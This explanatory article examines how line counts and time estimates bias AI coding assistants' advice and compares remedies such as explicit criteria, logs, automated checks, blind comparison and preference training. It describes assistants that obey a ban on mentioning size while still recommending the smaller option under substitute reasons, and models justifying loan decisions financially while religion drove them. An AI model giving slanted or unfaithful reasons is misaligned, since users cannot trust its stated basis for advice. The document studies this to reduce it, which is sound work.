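A ban can completely stop an assistant from mentioning a criterion without changing anything else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant without a ban would recommend option A for its small size 60% of the time, option A for its lower risk 20% of the time, and option B because the bug is in twelve files 20% of the time. Now suppose the ban only stops the assistant from writing about size.

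If the assistant names its choice first, it still picks A 80% of the time and then always cites risk. If it gives its reason first, the two remaining reasons are equally likely, and A's share falls to 50%. Real bans may do more than this, because the model reads them before it writes anything. But the example shows how an assistant could fully obey a ban on words and still give the same advice, without anything like concealment. The probability of "600 lines" moves to other continuations, and the ones that fit best after "I recommend A" are other arguments for A.

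In the date-parsing answer, the assistant might replace "600 lines" with "invasive", "higher risk" or "out of scope". Each phrase can express a concern that a good engineer would share.

| Phrase about option B | A genuine concern | Size in other words |
|---|---|---|
| "invasive" | Another team's program depends on the code that B replaces | B changes a lot of code |
| "higher risk" | The American supplier's file needs a different date order | Twelve files are more than one |
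| "out of scope" | The user has frozen the other eleven files until a release | The user complained about only one date |

It helps to ask whether an objection would still apply if B were only 20 lines long. The supplier's file would be just as much of a problem, and the user can open it to check. The objection that "twelve files are more than one" would be much weaker.

Even this check can mislead, because the assistant may have looked for problems only in the option it already disfavoured. Option A is risky too, because eleven files will keep swapping days and months. An answer that calls B risky without mentioning this may be slanted even if every statement in it is true.

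The ban also doesn't replace size with another criterion, such as how many of the twelve files will read dates correctly afterwards. The assistant can therefore arrive at the same ranking by considering things that correlate with size, such as review time.

The best evidence for this explanation comes from loan decisions rather than engineering advice. Models justified those decisions on financial grounds while religion was affecting them. Cowork's move from "defer" to "carry-forward" is closer to engineering advice, but it is a single case. Nobody has counted how often assistants use "invasive" or "higher risk" before and after a ban on line counts, though that would be easy to do. The explanation is also too easy to apply, since a suspicious user could dismiss *any* argument for option A as really being about size.

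### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations make different predictions, some of which a user can test in a few minutes.

| If the ban fails because | Then we should see |
|---|---|
| It names the forbidden thing | An instruction that mentions neither lines nor hours works better than one that forbids them by name |
| The assistant ranks it below another aim | The ban fails more often when something competes with it, such as a failing test, and the answer may mention the rule while breaking it |
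| It conflicts with another instruction | The same ban works once the conflicting sentence is gone, or in a bare chat without the harness |
| It gets lost among rules or in a long session | The ban works in a fresh session with few rules, fades later and works again after a reminder |
| It removes only the wording | The figures disappear from the first answer on, but the recommendation still changes if someone swaps the options' sizes |

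Each test needs repeated runs, and more than one cause may act at once. For example, a long instruction file could weaken the ban enough that the assistant follows "keep it minimal" instead.

Two explanations are less likely for the user whose assistant dropped the figures but still recommended the patch. If the assistant had lost track of the ban, it would probably have cited line counts again. If the forbidden words had primed it, those words should have been more likely to appear, and they didn't. A competing aim, a conflicting instruction and a change of wording all remain possible. The assistant may also have a sound technical reason for preferring A, in which case swapping the sizes should not change the recommendation.

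## What reduces the influence of size and time estimates?

A user can try to correct the figures an assistant reports, change the reasons it considers, or keep the figures out of the decision. No published experiment appears to have tested any of these remedies on a choice between two engineering options. The table orders the remedies from changes in wording, which take a few minutes, to further training, which usually only a model's developer can do.

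| Remedy | Acts mainly on | Closest test |
|---|---|---|
| Stating the criteria and the real costs | The reasons | Whether agents follow an outdated file or the existing code |
| Clocks and logs of past durations | The figures | Recalling elapsed time, and deciding when to look something up again |
| Automatic checks | Words, commands and code | Project rules in 300 bug-fixing tasks |
| Blind comparison | The decision | Decisions about people, with race and gender removed |
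| Further training | The decision | Deciding when to look something up again |

### Replacing the criteria

An assistant that may not weigh size still has to choose on some basis. The written rules that worked best on coding agents provided one. Xu and Wu's sentence told agents to trust the existing code over an outdated file, and Cowork's developer described how a finished response should end. For the date-parsing program, a user could write something like this, which nobody has tested:

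> When you compare ways to fix a problem, first say which of the places that have the fault will work after each option and which will not. Then say what the option could break, naming the file and the input, and finally what people will have to maintain or repair later. Recommend an option based on these answers. Only then estimate the time each option will take. On this project, an agent usually writes a change like this in about 10 minutes, and a person reviews it in 1 to 2 hours. Add any testing that people must do. Let time change the recommendation only if the extra human hours exceed the hours the option saves, or if I have given you a deadline. Tell me if it did.

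To answer the first question, the assistant has to state that option A leaves eleven files wrong before it recommends anything. If the assistant is also asked to name a file and an input when it claims an option is risky, the reader can check that claim.

Placing size and time estimates after the recommendation can reduce their influence. A model predicts each word from the words before it, so a line count it has already written can bias the recommendation toward the smaller option. Some influence can remain, because the model may estimate sizes in its reasoning before it starts the answer, and a phrase like "twelve files" suggests a large change even without a line count.

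According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code sends CLAUDE.md as a user message after the system prompt, with no guarantee that the model will comply. An instruction typed only into the chat can disappear when Claude Code summarizes a long session to free up space, but the program rereads the project's main CLAUDE.md from disk. Users can also audit their instruction files for contradictions. The audit could find a request for small solutions that conflicts with the new criteria, but by default it doesn't cover the system prompt. Users can give the criteria the same level as the system prompt by appending them to it when they start Claude Code.

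A user who has already told the assistant several times not to judge options by size or time may get better results from a new session. Anthropic's guide to best practices recommends starting one with a more specific prompt after two failed corrections, because the old session is full of failed attempts.

### Clocks and logs

An agent with a clock can report almost exactly how long a finished session took, but it makes recommendations before the work starts. A log of past jobs would be more useful at that point. Each entry could record the task, the minutes the agent took, and the hours people spent on review and testing. If the last five similar changes took the agent between six and fourteen minutes, an estimate of "several days" is plainly wrong. New entries would also reflect the speed of faster models, unlike the fixed "10 minutes" in the sample instruction.

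Some indirect evidence suggests that a log could help. GPT-5's estimates improved after Garikaparthi told it that an earlier one had been wrong, and a model estimated story points more accurately when given five examples from the same project. But nobody appears to have tested whether a log improves agents' forecasts or their advice.

*Ask the Tool, Don't Guess* (2026) argues that it is impossible to know how long a command will take before it starts, but that the program has this information once it is running. In its example, a compiler has reached file 40 of 66, but the harness has switched off the progress counter and the agent has filtered the remaining output. This is a reason to measure the progress of commands that are already running. For choosing between options, a typical range from a log would be enough, because the user only needs to know whether the job takes minutes or days.

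Even a correct figure may not affect what an agent does. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar et al., 2025) tested whether agents take elapsed time into account when deciding whether to look something up again. For example, an agent should recheck a share price that the user asked for three hours ago, but it can answer from the conversation if the user asked about an airline's baggage rules three minutes ago.

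The researchers built 1,864 conversations from 76 scenarios. In 29 scenarios the facts hardly change, in 25 they change from time to time, and in 22 they can change within seconds or minutes. Each conversation had three versions with different gaps before the user's last question, for a total of 5,592 cases. At least five people judged whether the agent should call a tool or answer directly in each case, and the researchers kept the 3,016 cases with a clear preference. They scored the models as follows:

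score = ½ × (share of "call a tool" cases where the model called one + share of "answer directly" cases where it did not)

A model that always calls a tool scores 50%, as does a model that never calls one. Without timestamps, the best of 18 models scored just above 55%. With a timestamp on every message, none scored above 65%. Stating the elapsed time outright, as in "2 minutes passed", so that the models didn't have to subtract, made no difference for most of them and added at most 1 to 4% for the others.

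Timestamps made most models call tools more often, including when people thought it unnecessary. Models also called tools more often in longer conversations, even when a similar amount of time had passed, so they may have been using the number of messages to estimate elapsed time. Although six Qwen3 models were given timestamps, their written reasoning included one in fewer than 4% of cases.

A general reminder to be aware of the time elapsed had little or no effect. Detailed rules with examples substantially improved OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini but did little for most of the other models. These results favor something like the sample instruction over "remember that you are fast", though it may not work with every model.

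All 18 models are from 2025 or earlier, but newer work reports a similar problem. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and Zhang, 2026) found that agents resuming a conversation after a break can obtain the current time but often fail to use it. Neither study concerns development time, but they suggest that an assistant could accept a correction from "several days" to "nine minutes" and still recommend the patch.

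### Turning rules into checks

A program can sometimes stop an agent from breaking a rule, which an instruction file can't do. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) describes a system that turns the rules in an AGENTS.md file into checks.

ContextCov first splits the file into separate rules and keeps track of the headings above each one, so that "Use pytest" under "Backend" and "Testing" applies only to backend tests. A language model rewrites each rule to make sense by itself and sorts it into one of four types. A coding agent then writes a check suited to that type. The examples in the table come from the instruction file for the code editor VS Code.

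| Rule | How ContextCov checks it |
|---|---|
| Never compile with a certain command | Intercepts the command and refuses to run it |
| Leave out unnecessary parentheses in short functions | Parses the code and searches for the pattern |
| Put files only in certain folders | Examines file locations and which files import which |
| Don't use another component's storage keys | Asks a language model, which can only issue a warning |

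Sharma tested the system with GPT-5.2 on 300 bug-fixing tasks from 12 Python projects. The agent did each task with the instruction file alone, with criticism from a second model (Claude Opus 4.5), and with ContextCov. The critic and the checks could each send the work back up to five times.

| | File alone | Second model | ContextCov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches with no detected violation | 67.0% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
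| Bugs fixed | 53.0% | 52.3% | 57.3% |
| Average rounds of feedback | none | 2.85 | 1.67 |
| Average time per task | 328 s | 461 s | 422 s |

The checks made the agent follow more of the rules, and it also fixed slightly more bugs. The compliance figures favour ContextCov, however, because its own checks determined what counted as a violation. People examined 384 violations that the checks had flagged in the projects' existing code and found that about 83% were real. The 50.3% for the second model is also doubtful, because Sharma reports identical results for those patches whether the checks or the critic judged them (151 clean patches and an average of 1.01 violations). One set of numbers may be a copying error.

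ContextCov can block a command or find a pattern in code because both are visible in what the agent does. A hidden preference for small changes isn't visible in a single answer, so no check of that answer can catch it. A language model used as a judge might flag "invasive" as a possible substitute for "600 lines", but it would have no more evidence than the user has.

Claude Code users can add their own checks with hooks. According to Anthropic's guide, a hook can add text to each prompt, which could include the elapsed time. A Stop hook runs whenever Claude finishes responding and can send it back to work with a reason. Claude Code overrides the hook if it blocks Claude from stopping eight times in a row without Claude using a tool in between. A hook can also ask a Claude model to make decisions that need judgement.

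A Stop hook that rejects every answer containing "days" would remove the time estimates but might leave the advice unchanged. A more useful hook would check that the answer gives the right comparison, such as how many files will still misread dates under each option, before any line count.

Hooks can do more once the user has decided what the result must be. In the date-parsing example, a Stop hook could test all twelve files and keep the agent working until each one reads its dates correctly, so Option A would fail. The agent could still pass by repairing the twelve copies separately, unless another check allowed only one module to parse dates. But by the time the user sets up these checks, they have already made the choice and don't need the assistant's recommendation.

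### Comparing the options blind

A user who wants a recommendation can ask for one in a session where the line counts and hours have never appeared. The best evidence for this comes from Christian and Mazor, who tested models on decisions about people. When the models had access to an answer produced without the potentially biasing information, their decisions were closer to those they made without that information.

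They first tried giving the models a rewritten scenario without race or gender in the same conversation and telling them to consider only that version. The models no longer systematically favoured particular groups, but their answers moved further from those they gave when they had never seen race or gender. The average distance rose from 3.85 to 7.25 for GPT-4.1 and from 1.34 to 3.81 for Qwen2.5-7B.

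Christian and Mazor then showed each model the answer that a fresh copy of it had given after reading only the rewritten scenario. Both models usually adopted that answer. Their decisions came closer to the blind ones than with any other method, and they no longer significantly favoured any group. If line counts bias models in the same way, opening a new session should work better than telling the model in the old session to disregard them.

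The models did not reliably set up the blind comparison themselves. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 consulted a copy in only 24% of cases, and a third of its requests still contained gendered pronouns. Words like "quick" or "sweeping" could similarly reveal an option's size, so the user should check the descriptions before passing them on.

It is also better for the user to read the blind answer directly. In another experiment, on 60 disputes between a user and someone else, GPT-4.1 followed its blind copy's answer 83% of the time when that answer favored the user and 76% of the time when it did not. A session that has already recommended the patch might similarly reject a blind answer that favors the module.

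For the date-parsing program, the user could tell the new session that option A fixes the bug in the file where a customer noticed it but leaves it in eleven others, while option B makes all twelve files use one shared parser. The user can then repeat the question with the options in the opposite order. Size is harder to hide than an applicant's race, which a lender can delete without losing relevant information. The descriptions can omit line counts and hours, but omitting "twelve files" would hide B's main advantage.

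Anthropic recommends a similar approach for finished code, in which a reviewer with a fresh context sees only the change and the criteria for judging it. The reviewer doesn't see the first session's arguments but can still see how large the change is. A second opinion also doesn't always help. In Sharma's experiment, criticism from a second model did not increase the share of bugs fixed.

### Further training

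Training changes a model's priors, so its effects don't depend on an instruction in every session. Cheng and colleagues trained five open models, each with at most eight billion parameters (adjustable numbers), on people's judgements about when to call a tool. They used direct preference optimization, a method that gives the model pairs of responses to the same prompt and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. For each pair, training tries to increase this margin:

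margin = β × (rise in log-probability of the preferred response − rise in log-probability of the rejected response) − δ

The rises are measured from the original model, and β is a constant. δ ranges from 0, when people were evenly divided, to 1.5, when they agreed completely, so clear cases have the most influence. Training used 50 scenarios, and testing used the other 26. All five models improved greatly, far more than most models did with timestamps or better prompts.

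A developer could train a model on engineering choices in the same way, using the judgements of experienced engineers. The larger option would have to be better in some pairs and worse in others, or the model might learn to prefer large changes. Nobody has published such an experiment, and users of commercial assistants generally can't run one on the model they use.

The differences between current models also suggest that training matters. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to work on the same task for different lengths of time. When the requested time was 16 times longer, GPT-6 Astra worked about 12 times longer and Fable 5.1 only about twice as long. Most of this gap remained when the researchers swapped the two models' harnesses. They suggest Astra's ability to do this could come from training tasks that reward following instructions about duration, but they did not test this.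 Astra's forecasts were still poor, so training one time-related skill may not improve another.

### What the remedies cost

The sample instruction is well over 100 words, and each added rule can make a model less likely to follow the others. Anthropic advises moving instructions that matter only sometimes into a skill, which Claude loads when relevant or when the user calls it by name. Checks and second sessions take extra time. ContextCov added about a minute and a half to tasks that took five and a half minutes without it.

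An assistant that ignores size may also build too much. If asked only for the most correct and maintainable option, it could propose a date library that supports calendars none of the customers use. Anthropic warns that a reviewer asked to find gaps will usually report some even when the work is sound, and that fixing all of them leads to needless abstractions and tests for impossible cases. It recommends limiting the reviewer to gaps that affect correctness or the stated requirements. A user could add the same limit to the sample instruction by asking the assistant which existing fault or requirement each part of an option addresses.

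A complete ban on estimates also removes information that people need. Someone who has to promise customers a date for the repair must know when a reviewer will be free and how long testing the old records will take. The user can ask for these estimates after choosing an option, and say who will do each part. Current agents' forecasts of their own time are typically off by a factor of about three, so a task forecast to take nine minutes could easily take three minutes or almost half an hour. Such a forecast is accurate enough if the migration testing will take four days.
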